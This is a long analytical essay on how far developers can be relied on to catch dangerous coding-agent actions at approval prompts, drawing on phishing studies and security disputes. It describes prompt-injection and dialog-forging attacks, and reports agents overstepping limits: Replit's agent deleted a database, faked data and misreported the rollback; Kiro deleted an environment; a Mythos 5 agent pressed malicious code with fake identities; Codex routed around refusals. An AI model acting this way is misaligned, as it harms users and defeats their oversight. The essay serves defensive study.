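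A threat model could reasonably expect many developers to refuse a request that plainly says `sudo`. It should be more careful about relying on their limit on sensitive data, because agents rarely ask for such access explicitly. Instead, an agent asks to run a program that reads the file containing the password. People may also state firmer limits than they choose in a tool. In Yan's experiment with people outside the software profession, most of those who wrote a rule for private information chose "ask" rather than "never".

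Developers may also be less wary of an agent's work in areas they know least. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed trusted the agent when it used a library or language they didn't know. One had shipped a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Careful reading doesn't catch errors that the reader can't recognize. This is a problem for a threat model that assumes expertise, since developers use agents partly for unfamiliar work.

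One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after they refused several of Codex's requests, it stopped asking but continued working, apparently by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set. Users often want an agent to look for an alternative, and doing so doesn't prove that it broke a rule. But refusing one command doesn't clearly forbid the result the command was meant to produce. A user can therefore catch a dangerous action and still suffer the harm if the agent reaches the same result in a way that doesn't prompt them.

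### Self-reports and company data

Surveys probably overstate how attentive developers are, because people forget routine clicks and may not like admitting that they approve commands unread. Answers also depend on how questions are worded. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. Both can be true if people save their attention for certain requests, but a report that quoted only the first number would make developers seem much more careful.

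The samples are also unlikely to represent developers in general. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, which may attract people with strong opinions about agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspected bots, responses that failed attention checks and many that were completed too quickly. The screening may have removed some genuine developers and kept some fraudulent answers, though the main results pointed in the same direction in both recruitment channels.

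The survey also didn't ask about allow rules, which makes the answers to its question about approvals harder to interpret. A developer who has allowed every shell command will rarely approve one without close review, because the agent rarely asks for approval. That developer could look more careful in the survey than a colleague who sees every prompt and approves a few without close review.

Company records don't depend on developers' memories, but outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that they often publish analyses of questions they chose themselves. In 2026 Anthropic let research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups were free to publish results inconvenient for Anthropic.

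The researchers never saw the conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one, and they received only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic says a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying text.

None of the three projects focused on approval prompts. A similar project could compare how often users refuse dangerous commands with how often they refuse harmless ones. If a model labelled the commands, researchers would first need to check its labels against a set labelled by hand.

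## Studies of phishing, attachments and security warnings

Researchers have studied phishing for decades. The best of this work avoids two problems with the evidence on coding agents, because it records what people do rather than what they say they do, and observes them in their ordinary jobs. The numbers don't carry over directly to coding agents, since an email differs from a shell command. But the research has tested whether users recognise phishing messages and suspicious attachments, so it is relevant to any threat model that relies on users to do so.

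### Two large trials of phishing training

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this at UC San Diego Health. During 2023, 19,789 employees received a simulated email in each of eight months, drawn from ten messages. One randomly chosen group saw only an error page after clicking, while four other groups saw different kinds of training.

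The click rate depended mostly on the message. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about a suspended Outlook account, but 30.8% clicked one about vacation policy. The hospital's training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, far less than an attacker could raise it by choosing a more convincing message. For the vacation email, 31.0% of the untrained group clicked, while the rates in the trained groups ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%.

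The failures were also spread across the workforce. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. People who failed only once or twice accounted for about two-thirds of all clicks, so most clicks didn't come from a small careless group. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. A clean record over several months therefore isn't a good reason to assume someone will recognise the next message.

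Over half of the training sessions shown to people who clicked ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than people who received the same kind of training but didn't finish it. The exercise may have helped, or more careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. A separate annual security course made no measurable difference. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it.

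An earlier trial had a worse result for training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company, with businesses including logistics, finance and IT services, for 15 months. The company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails, and a random half saw a training page after falling for one. That half performed 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password on a fake site, compared with 2,155 in the other half. Employees could close the training page, so the trial doesn't show what compulsory training would do.

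One possible explanation is that the page reassured people. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is a guess that still needs testing. Ho and colleagues also describe a later trial by Lain's group in which training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning people about the consequences of failing again. The benefit may come mainly from being reminded that phishing exists.

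The trials have found both small benefits and small harms from ordinary phishing training. Neither result would justify a threat model that treats completing a security course as evidence that users will recognise an attack.

### Whether technical skill helped

Lain and colleagues sorted employees by how they used computers at work, though they didn't measure security expertise. People who mostly used one specialised program, such as shop staff with a point-of-sale system, fell for phishing more often than the rest. Office workers who used computers all day didn't differ significantly from people who rarely used them.

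This is a weak test of skill, because the office group included marketing and accounting staff as well as IT staff. Frequent computer users did report more of the simulated phishing they received (22%) than infrequent users (10.2%) or users of specialised programs (7.6%). Familiarity with computers may therefore help people recognise phishing, even if it does less to stop them clicking.

Lain and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to software companies. Ho and colleagues' statistical models account for the message, the month and each person's past failures, but not for technical skill. So neither these trials nor the experiments on approval prompts separate security-trained developers from everyone else.

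### Links, passwords and attachments

Ho and colleagues counted any click on the link as a failure, but a click doesn't always lead to harm. Some people who clicked might have stopped when a page asked for their password.

Lain and colleagues measured both clicks and the dangerous actions that could follow. For most of their five emails with links, the dangerous action was submitting a password or other credentials. For the three with attachments, it was enabling macros, small programs inside an Office document. Across 117,864 emails, employees clicked in 5.67% and performed the dangerous action in 4.14%, or 73% as often.

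The 73% figure overstates how often people who clicked a link went on to the dangerous action. The company couldn't detect people who opened an attachment and closed it without enabling macros, so Lain and colleagues set the number of attachment clicks equal to the number of times people enabled macros. Every recorded attachment click therefore counts as a dangerous action, which raises the combined figure. Some of the people counted as taking the dangerous action after clicking a link may also have typed in a fake password. Because the totals combine both kinds of email, they don't show whether people handle attachments better than links.

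One simulated email carried a spreadsheet that supposedly listed the company's new management levels. Opening the file was harmless by itself, because a real attacker's program could have run only after the employee pressed two more buttons, one to enable editing and one to activate the content. These extra steps were useful because they gave someone who had opened the file out of curiosity a chance to stop. A person who opens a hostile software project may not get that chance.

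### Phishing emails written by language models

People often learn to spot phishing by its clumsy wording or generic greeting, and a language model can remove both. It is harder to say how much more often people fall for the resulting messages.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on 7,741 university employees. The study's system searched the web for each person's email address, built a short profile from the results and wrote a matching message, for about three cents per email. For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote 100 personalised messages by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Other employees received generic emails written by either a language model or a person.

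| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a language model | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a language model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

(Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0%, because they divide by emails sent instead of emails delivered.)

The language model wrote generic phishing about as well as a person. Its main advantage was that it could personalise emails quickly. A skilled human got more than twice as many clicks per message, but would have needed about 386 hours, at seven minutes per email, to produce the 3,310 emails the system sent.

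Some of the gap in click rates between personalised and generic emails may come from differences in who received them. The system couldn't personalise emails to people with no public information, so those people received only generic ones. As a check, smaller groups with public information also received generic emails, and their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%. A comparison of similar recipients would probably still favour personalisation, but by a smaller margin than the headline figures.

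The test conditions could have raised or lowered the click rates. The university had told staff a week earlier that phishing training was under way and asked them to delete suspicious emails, which should have lowered the rates. It also stopped its spam filter from blocking the messages, and a real attacker wouldn't have that help.

A smaller experiment produced much higher rates. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people for *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026). The click rate was 12% for a control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails with human help. If the four groups were about equal in size, each of the three higher rates has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, so expert and automated emails may differ in effectiveness more than these results suggest.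 An earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), reports that the participants had signed up for the study, so they may have been readier to open unfamiliar messages than employees at work.

Neither experiment singles out software developers. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, the people with the most public information clicked least often on personalised emails, so developers may not be easy targets even though many have years of public code and discussion for a model to read. The lower click rate could be due to the people themselves or to what the model did with longer profiles.

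BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work, recommends that organisations assume personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and apply their containment measures accordingly. This is more cautious than assuming that users are security-aware, and the click rates support it.

### Warnings that people heed

Warnings worked much better than training in the company trial. Lain and colleagues randomly divided the employees into three groups. One saw no warning on the simulated emails. Another saw a short warning at the top to be careful because the email "looks suspicious". The third saw a longer version that listed reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address.

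| Warning | Clicks | Dangerous actions | Dangerous actions per 100 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 2,994 | 7.6 |
| Short | 1,427 | 998 | 2.5 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 893 | 2.3 |

(The last column treats the three groups as equal in size, which they very nearly were.)

A single generic sentence cut dangerous actions by two-thirds. The table also shows that the trial's overall rates understate how often people fall for phishing without help, because they mix all three groups. The overall click rate was 5.67%, but the unwarned group clicked about 10% of the emails.

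The warnings had the advantage over approval prompts of being rare and always correct. The company put them only on simulated phishing emails, and each employee saw at most eight in 15 months. A real mail filter would also flag some legitimate messages. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that employees may have learned to treat the warning as a sure sign of a bad email, or even of a training exercise, so the effect could shrink in normal use.

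Rarity is probably a large part of the explanation. Lain and colleagues reviewed earlier research, including Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings, and concluded that carefully timed warnings generally work but can lose some of their effect if they appear too often. For the loss of effect, they cite a study by Vance and colleagues that used repeated brain scans to track habituation and also examined "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance. The fall in refusals over a session in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with habituation.

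A warning also has to be specific, appearing on dangerous items and not on harmless ones. A longer explanation of the danger doesn't make it more specific. The detailed warning contained more information than the short one, but it marked the same emails and wasn't reliably more effective. An approval prompt appears for nearly everything, so it doesn't distinguish dangerous commands from routine ones.

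Makers of coding agents might therefore gain more by choosing better moments to interrupt than by writing longer prompts. But the result on detail may not carry over fully, because most employees already know what a suspicious email is, so one sentence is enough to put them on guard. A developer who sees a dense shell script may need an explanation to understand the risk.

The third property of a good warning is a safe default, meaning that nothing bad happens if the person does nothing. Email largely has this property, because a phishing email that goes unread usually does no harm. Employees in the company trial reported about 9% of the simulated phishing emails, clicked about 6%, and did neither with roughly 85%. The company didn't record which emails people opened, so many of that 85% may have gone unread.

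A busy person can ignore a phishing email about vacation policy indefinitely. Ignoring an agent's approval prompt also stops a dangerous command, but it stops the user's own work too, so they have to answer if they want the build fixed. The inattention that protects people from phishing therefore puts them at risk when they answer approval prompts.

A 6% click rate therefore doesn't show that people would refuse 94% of dangerous commands. The share of phishing emails that people report is closer to a catch rate, because people normally have to notice something wrong before reporting an email. Even that comparison is rough, since some people who recognise phishing just delete it.

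### Fake job tasks and pasted commands

Some attackers target developers with requests that make opening unfamiliar code seem normal. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) draws on Microsoft's description of the Contagious Interview campaign, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download malicious projects and mark them as trusted. The code editor then ran a task that the project defined.

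The usual advice about phishing helps little here. Job applicants expect messages from strangers, a take-home programming test is a normal reason to open a stranger's project, and refusing could cost them the job. Reports of the campaign show that some developers fell for it, but don't give the share who recognised the trick.

Coding agents can make trusting a project more consequential. Datadog Security Labs, whose parent company sells security products for these agents, tested Codex and Claude Code and found that a project could run its own code after the user trusted the folder but before they typed anything. Approval prompts for shell commands came too late to prevent this. People disagree about whether this behaviour is a flaw or just what trusting a folder means. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in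 a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

The spreadsheet in the company trial did nothing until the employee enabled its macros, so the risky step came after they had seen the file. With a hostile project, however, someone using a coding agent may have to accept the risk before they can work normally. A careful developer could inspect the project first, but Datadog points out that an attack can succeed if the reviewer misses a single hiding place.

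Another scam persuades people to run the attacker's command themselves. A web page shows a fake error or a fake check that the visitor is human, with instructions to fix the problem by pasting a command into the terminal. The visitor may never open an attachment or see a false login page, so the cues taught in phishing training can be absent. Developers may be less suspicious than other people because real installation guides also ask them to paste commands.

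When a coding agent reads such a page, the attacker no longer has to persuade anyone to open a terminal. The agent may propose the command as the next step of its task, and the user only has to approve it. The approval prompt lets the user look at the command away from the page's instructions and false urgency, but it also presents the command as the agent's suggestion, which may make it seem more trustworthy than the same text on an unfamiliar website. The agent could also recognise the trick and refuse, which would leave the user safer than if they had visited the page alone.

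### When the agent reads the message

People get some protection from phishing by ignoring emails, and employees in the company trial ignored most of the phishing emails. An agent told to sort the inbox removes that protection because it will process all of them, including the ones its user would never have opened.

The agent might also be better than its user at spotting phishing, but this depends heavily on its setup. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested email agents under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives to a model. It found failure rates above 97% under prompts chosen to make the agents fail, compared with roughly 9% to 20% for people in the simulations it cites. A sensibly configured agent should do much better than this worst case, but companies that hand their email to an agent can't assume it will be even as vigilant as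 their staff.

A manipulated agent can also hide what happened. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which participants hid instructions in content that agents would read. Coding agents featured in 15 of the 41 scenarios. In 34 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of the attack. The other seven required only the harmful action.

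In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant follows these instructions and gives a normal-looking summary of the other emails. The user can't detect the attack from the summary, because the only sign of it is the missing message. Even someone with years of phishing training would have to check the inbox themselves to notice.

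The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. These figures don't measure the risk of a typical session, because participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be more or less resistant. But an attacker who can try many times doesn't need a high success rate.

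Dziemian and colleagues judged the agents' answers against written criteria and didn't ask real users whether they noticed anything. Most agents keep a record of their actions, where a user could find the harmful step, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The competition didn't test this claim, but it is plausible, since few of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed looked at the agent's logs.

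A final answer that conceals an attack mainly deceives users who review the result. If a coding agent has to ask before running the harmful command, the approval prompt can still reveal the attack. But competition organisers chose harmful actions related to the agent's existing task, such as adding a backdoor while fixing a bug. In a mode that accepts file edits without asking, the user would have to find the backdoor during review, after reading in the agent's summary that the bug is fixed.

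### Employees who warn each other

The strongest evidence for vigilance comes from looking at employees as a group. An employer doesn't need everyone to recognise a phishing email if a few people spot it and report it quickly enough to protect the others.

Lain and colleagues tested this with a button in the company's mail program that let employees report suspicious messages. About 10% of the reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these rates they estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very likely come within five minutes. Reporting stayed steady over the 15 months, with no sign of fatigue. Employees who heard that they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more.

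The reports were useful even though only about 68% were accurate, or 79% if spam counts as correct. Software sorted them first, so the IT department had only about 1.5 emails a day to examine. During the last five months, employees submitted 918 reports of real phishing, from which Lain and colleagues identified 252 campaigns with a total of 28,830 emails.

The arithmetic explains why a group can succeed where individuals mostly fail. If each person has a probability *p* of recognising an attack, and their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* people recognises it is:

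1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 20 developers had the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the chance that at least one would refuse the same dangerous command would be about 95%. At 5%, the rate late in a session, it would be about 64%. The true chance is probably lower because people's judgements aren't independent, and a command that an attacker has disguised as routine work will fool most of the 20.

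A developer who refuses a malicious package's command without reporting it does not protect their colleagues. Coding agents could offer a way to report a suspicious command beside the options to approve or refuse it, so that a security team could block the package for everyone. People who are unsure could then ask for a second opinion without proving the command was dangerous. The harness would need to hold the command until someone replied, because otherwise it could do damage before anyone read the report.

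Even a fast warning comes too late for the first victims, and people who fall for an attack often don't realise it. In the company trial, only 6% of employees who performed the dangerous action and weren't shown the training page reported the email immediately afterwards.

Shared vigilance also works only when the same danger reaches several people. A malicious skill, package or fake job test may reach hundreds of developers, so an early report can protect many of them. But when an agent misunderstands "clean up old branches", the mistake happens in one session, on one project. Nobody else has seen that command, so only the user looking at the prompt can stop it.

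## Incidents and disputed vulnerability reports

An approval prompt lets a user stop a mistake only if the agent shows the prompt. In two of the best-known accidents with coding agents, the agent apparently didn't show one, so reading prompts carefully would not have helped.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, an online coding service. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

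Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. SFist (2025) describes screenshots he shared in which the agent wrote that it had disregarded a direction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". That direction was in effect a request for approval prompts, but it was given to the model. Apparently nothing in Replit's software enforced it, so the agent could run the destructive command without waiting for approval.

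Lemkin noticed the agent's misbehavior and objected to it, but he had no control that would enforce his objections. In posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. After the deletion he tried to impose another code freeze, and the agent violated that one too. He concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps.

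Vigilance could have helped Lemkin after the deletion. The agent told him that Replit couldn't restore the database, and he believed it until he tried the rollback function, which worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. But the same passage referred to the "development environment", so a user could reasonably have doubted that the rollback covered live data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge a claim like the agent's, which would have shortened the scare but not prevented the deletion.

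News reports gave a lot of space to the agent's statement that it had "panicked". The statement is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model will produce an explanation when asked for one, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode. The separation works even if the user notices nothing. The planning mode is close to the freeze Lemkin wanted, but users turn it on as a setting instead of asking the model for it.

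### A home directory and a cloud service

In December 2025, a user asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old repository, and it ran a command that deleted the user's entire home directory, including the keychain where a Mac stores passwords. The data was unrecoverable. The Japanese technology site @IT describes the case in an article about a review of serious agent incidents by Docker, a container software company. It is unclear from the article whether Claude Code asked for approval first, which makes the case harder to interpret.

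Without knowing whether the user approved the command, we can't tell from this case how well users read prompts. If the user did approve it, they failed to read or understand it, since it targeted the home directory. If an allow rule or bypass mode let it through, the user never had a chance to refuse. Claude Code now asks before deleting the home directory even in bypass mode, which would help users who have turned prompts off but not those who approve them without reading.

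More people have described an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the same month. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. According to GeekWire, the newspaper also quoted a senior AWS employee as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

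Amazon disputes this version. In a February 2026 rebuttal, it attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it.

The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment, and a badly configured role would explain why it could. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes, but that in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error. According to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent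 Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, Amazon also maintains that Kiro requests authorisation by default. Kiro should therefore have needed approval before deleting the environment, but if the newspaper's source is right, it went ahead without any. Amazon hasn't said whether anyone saw a prompt for the deletion itself.

By "user error", Amazon means giving a tool too much access beforehand, rather than approving an action that should have been refused. A more attentive engineer might have stopped the deletion, but only if Kiro had requested approval, and the excessive permissions would still have been in place for the next mistake. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, which adds a second person's judgement before access is granted.

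The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates another public correction to 11 March, when Amazon responded to reports about outages on its shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. This is a reasonable diagnosis, and in giving it Amazon concedes that its systems should limit the damage from user errors.

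### A maintainer who refused malicious code

In one recent case, people did catch the danger. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious incident, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

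The maintainer had help from a member of the public who, according to AISI, was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. This was apparently the student described in SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The student warned the maintainer that the code would install malware, and the agent used a second account to try to discredit him.

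Refusing was easier for this maintainer than for a developer at an approval prompt. Proposed code doesn't affect an open-source project until a maintainer accepts it, so an outsider had time to look at it. The code was available to read and came from a stranger, and the maintainer didn't need it to finish their own work. A developer who has asked an agent to fix a build has few of these advantages, because the approval request comes from their own tool and their work stops until they answer.

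AISI didn't find the outcome very reassuring. It writes that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that alert people stopped them rather than a technical safeguard that would reliably hold back a more capable agent. It also urges caution in generalising, since the testers had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. One refusal is also not enough to estimate a catch rate. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from these runs, but incident reports generally miss cases where maintainers accept malicious code without noticing.

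### Prompts that careful reading could catch

In disputed vulnerability reports, researchers and the vendor often agree about what the software does but disagree about whether the user or the vendor is responsible for the result.

Checkmarx, which sells software-security products, sent Anthropic two such reports about Claude Code in August 2025. The first described a way for a project's contents to add an unwanted command to one that Claude Code proposed. Anthropic closed the report with an automated reply noting that Claude Code had shown a prompt that let the user reject the command.

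Checkmarx's researchers then set out to show that approval prompts may offer little protection. *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* reports their second finding, that outside text could shape an approval prompt so that the dangerous part was easy to overlook. Every developer they tested approved it. The researchers don't say how many they tested, so the result shows that the deception can work but not how often it would.

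Anthropic's staff again ruled the report outside the company's threat model. They wrote that "users are responsible for carefully reviewing all permission prompts", including scrolling up to see the whole prompt. They added that they would be interested in any command that ran without the user's consent.

Checkmarx acknowledged that Anthropic's explanations were consistent and clear. Its objection was mainly practical. Phishing victims can also detect the fraud in theory, but most people at least know that phishing exists, whereas users generally don't know that someone else's text can shape their agent's approval prompts. Checkmarx also saw no reasonable prevention tools that organisations could deploy at the time.

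Anthropic's position is most persuasive here, because the whole command was in the prompt and a patient reader could have found it. An unusually long prompt is also a reason for suspicion. But the ruling is a poor prediction of what users will do. In Anthropic's own experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command that nobody had tried to hide.

Checkmarx's December 2025 follow-up, *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, reports that an attacker could also influence the one-line description shown with a command. This is a bigger problem for people who read only part of the prompt, as some developers told Salerno and colleagues they did. Checkmarx suggests generating the description only after the command is final, so that it matches what will run.

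The follow-up also covers Microsoft's Copilot Chat, an assistant for the code editor VS Code. Checkmarx reported in October 2025 that injected text could change how an approval dialog looked. Microsoft closed the report in November without a fix, saying that the behaviour required several non-default actions by the user, that it didn't reproduce reliably, and that the product displayed warnings. But it also called the report "a thoughtful observation" and passed it to its engineers, who would explore how to make the behaviour more transparent.

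Checkmarx's own test supports part of this ruling, because the misleading display appeared only after the user had answered and so couldn't have affected the decision. In its letter, Microsoft also relies on the broader principle that users work in environments where they "review and trust the code they choose to run". That is a lot to expect of someone who has just downloaded a project with thousands of files, perhaps to have an agent explain it.

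### A prompt that names the wrong file

*GhostApproval*, a disputed July 2026 report from the cloud-security vendor Wiz, reports that a coding agent's approval prompt could name a harmless project file while the agent wrote to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. Even a user who read the prompt carefully could miss this. Wiz found versions of the problem in six coding agents.

| Agent | When the user could object | Vendor's response at publication |
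|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | After the write | Fixed in May |
| Google Antigravity | Before the write | Fixed in May |
| Cursor | Before the write | Fixed, advisory in June |
| Windsurf | After the write | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Augment | Never | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Claude Code | Before the write | Rejected the report; current versions warn |

In three of these agents, the file changed before the user had any say, so the user's consent can't be used to defend the change. Users of Antigravity, Cursor and Claude Code did consent, but to an edit of a different file.

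Anthropic replied to Wiz that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model". The user had confirmed that they trusted the folder before the session started, and had then approved the edit. Wiz acknowledges that this position is coherent, but replies that consent requires accurate information, and that a user's consent is "formally present but substantively empty" if they see the wrong file name.

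In Wiz's test, Claude Code identified the supposed project file in its reasoning as a configuration file for the user's command line, but its prompt asked only about the harmless name. This makes the ruling harder to defend. Some developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they looked for the file name, so the prompt was wrong about something users check.

Anthropic later gave a different answer. On 7 July it told Wiz that a warning for such edits had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report. Anthropic described the warning as proactive hardening that followed an internal review. It said its earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

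If users did see that warning, Anthropic has a much stronger case, because it isn't holding them responsible for something the prompt concealed. But the February ruling that Wiz quotes doesn't mention a warning, and Wiz lists version 2.1.42 for its finding, which, judging by its number, came after the version with the warning. The warning may have covered only some cases, or the two sides may have tested different things. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards warn users before writing to sensitive files in this way.

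The Hacker News reported no sign that attackers had used GhostApproval. It also noted that another company, Adversa AI, had published the same pattern in May after testing six agents, including some that Wiz hadn't covered. Since two teams found the same problem in so many products, it probably comes from a common design approach rather than one company's mistake.

### What "trust this folder" covers

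Anthropic's answer to Wiz relied partly on the trust dialog, so the information it gives users matters. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) examined this dialog in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. In all four, accepting it allowed a project to start any MCP servers specified in its files, with the user's full privileges and without another prompt. MCP servers are add-on programs that give an agent extra tools.

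All four dialogs had "yes" or "trust" as the default answer, but they differed in what they disclosed:

| Agent | Warned about MCP servers | Listed the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Claude Code's dialog disclosed more before version 2.1. It included a warning that a project's MCP settings could execute code, and an option to trust the folder with those servers disabled. The newer dialog reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and adds that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files there.

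Anthropic declined the report because, in its view, trusting a folder means consenting to the project's whole configuration. It had patched an earlier flaw that let programs start before the user answered the trust dialog, because that bypassed the user's consent. It considers starting them after the user accepts to be intended behavior.

Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Adversa AI accepts Anthropic's right to draw the boundary at the "trust this folder" dialog, but argues that the dialog doesn't tell people what they are agreeing to. Adversa AI says a reasonable user would think they were trusting the code in the folder, not letting it run immediately with access to login keys and other projects.

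The dialog does mention executing files, which counts in Anthropic's favour. The disclosure may make little difference to a developer who was going to build and run the project anyway, because a malicious build script could do the same damage. It matters much more to someone who opened the project so that the agent could help them decide whether it was safe, because they have to decide whether to trust the project before the agent can help.

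Adversa AI also points to an inconsistency in Claude Code's warnings. If a project's settings try to turn on bypass mode, Claude Code shows a separate red warning that defaults to "No, exit". It shows no such warning when a project approves its own MCP servers, even though those servers can run programs without waiting for the model to act. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that an extra layer of defence on one isn't evidence of a missing boundary on the other. This may explain how the difference arose, but a user who sees a strong warning in one case could still reasonably take its absence in the other as a sign of lower risk.

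The argument from consent is weakest when Claude Code runs on an automated build server. No trust dialog appears there, so a stranger's proposed change could start a program without anyone approving it. Whoever set up the server can't have judged code that didn't exist yet, even if setting it up might count as consenting in advance.

Organisations can block project-defined servers for all their developers through centrally managed settings, which a project can't override. Adversa AI's technology chief, Alex Polyakov, told Help Net Security that he hadn't often seen companies do this. He sells security for AI agents, so he has an interest in describing the problem as widespread, but he may also see more configurations than most people.

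### Consent to something the user wasn't shown

Vendors have good reasons to treat consent as a boundary. Any tool that can run commands can do harm with its user's approval, and Magpie's maintainers set a similar boundary. Anthropic has also applied its rule consistently, so researchers know what to look for.

This reasoning assumes that the user could have known what they were approving. A user with unlimited patience and expertise who read every word of the prompt would have caught the hidden command in Checkmarx's second report. They couldn't have caught the GhostApproval edit, because the prompt showed only the harmless name. Claude Code's trust dialog wouldn't have shown them which programs were about to start either. To find out, they would have had to inspect the project's files beforehand, which is a much larger task than answering a prompt.

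When a GhostApproval prompt shows no warning, the user's approval of the edit gives Anthropic's position little support. That position then rests mostly on the user's earlier decision to trust the folder. But trusting a project doesn't mean trusting every change made inside it, which is partly why it is useful to ask about individual edits.

A folder's contents can also change after the user has trusted it. Claude Code normally remembers the user's trust decision for each directory, so a decision made in January may cover a file that a colleague merges in June. Users can also judge the publisher carefully and still be wrong. In June 2026, The Hacker News reported that a worm had planted files for coding agents in a Microsoft repository, so that its code ran as soon as a developer opened the project. GitHub disabled 73 affected Microsoft repositories. Many competent developers would have said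 "yes" to a dialog asking whether they trusted Microsoft's code.

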